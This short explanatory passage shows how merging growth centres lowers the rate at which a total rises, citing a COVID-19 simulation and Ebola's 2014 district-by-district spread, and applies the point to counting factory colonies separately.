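**Merging centres.** Nine equal, separate discs have three times as much edge as one disc with the same total area. While they stay apart, the square root of the total count rises three times as fast as for one disc. Once they merge, this rate falls, even though the frontier moves as fast as before. *Quadratic growth during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Brandenburg, 2022) simulated nine centres, and the rate fell almost threefold after they merged, to the value for a single patch. An analyst who saw only the total might wrongly attribute the slowdown to worse transport or new restrictions.

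New centres have the opposite effect and can hide a slowdown in local growth. In 2014, Ebola reached another district every 10 to 13 days on average in each of the three worst-affected countries. Chowell and colleagues found that cases within most districts grew roughly linearly or as the square of time, while national totals looked exponential for months. Seeding new colonies could likewise keep an industry's total growing exponentially after every established colony has become surface-limited, so analysts should count each colony's factories separately.
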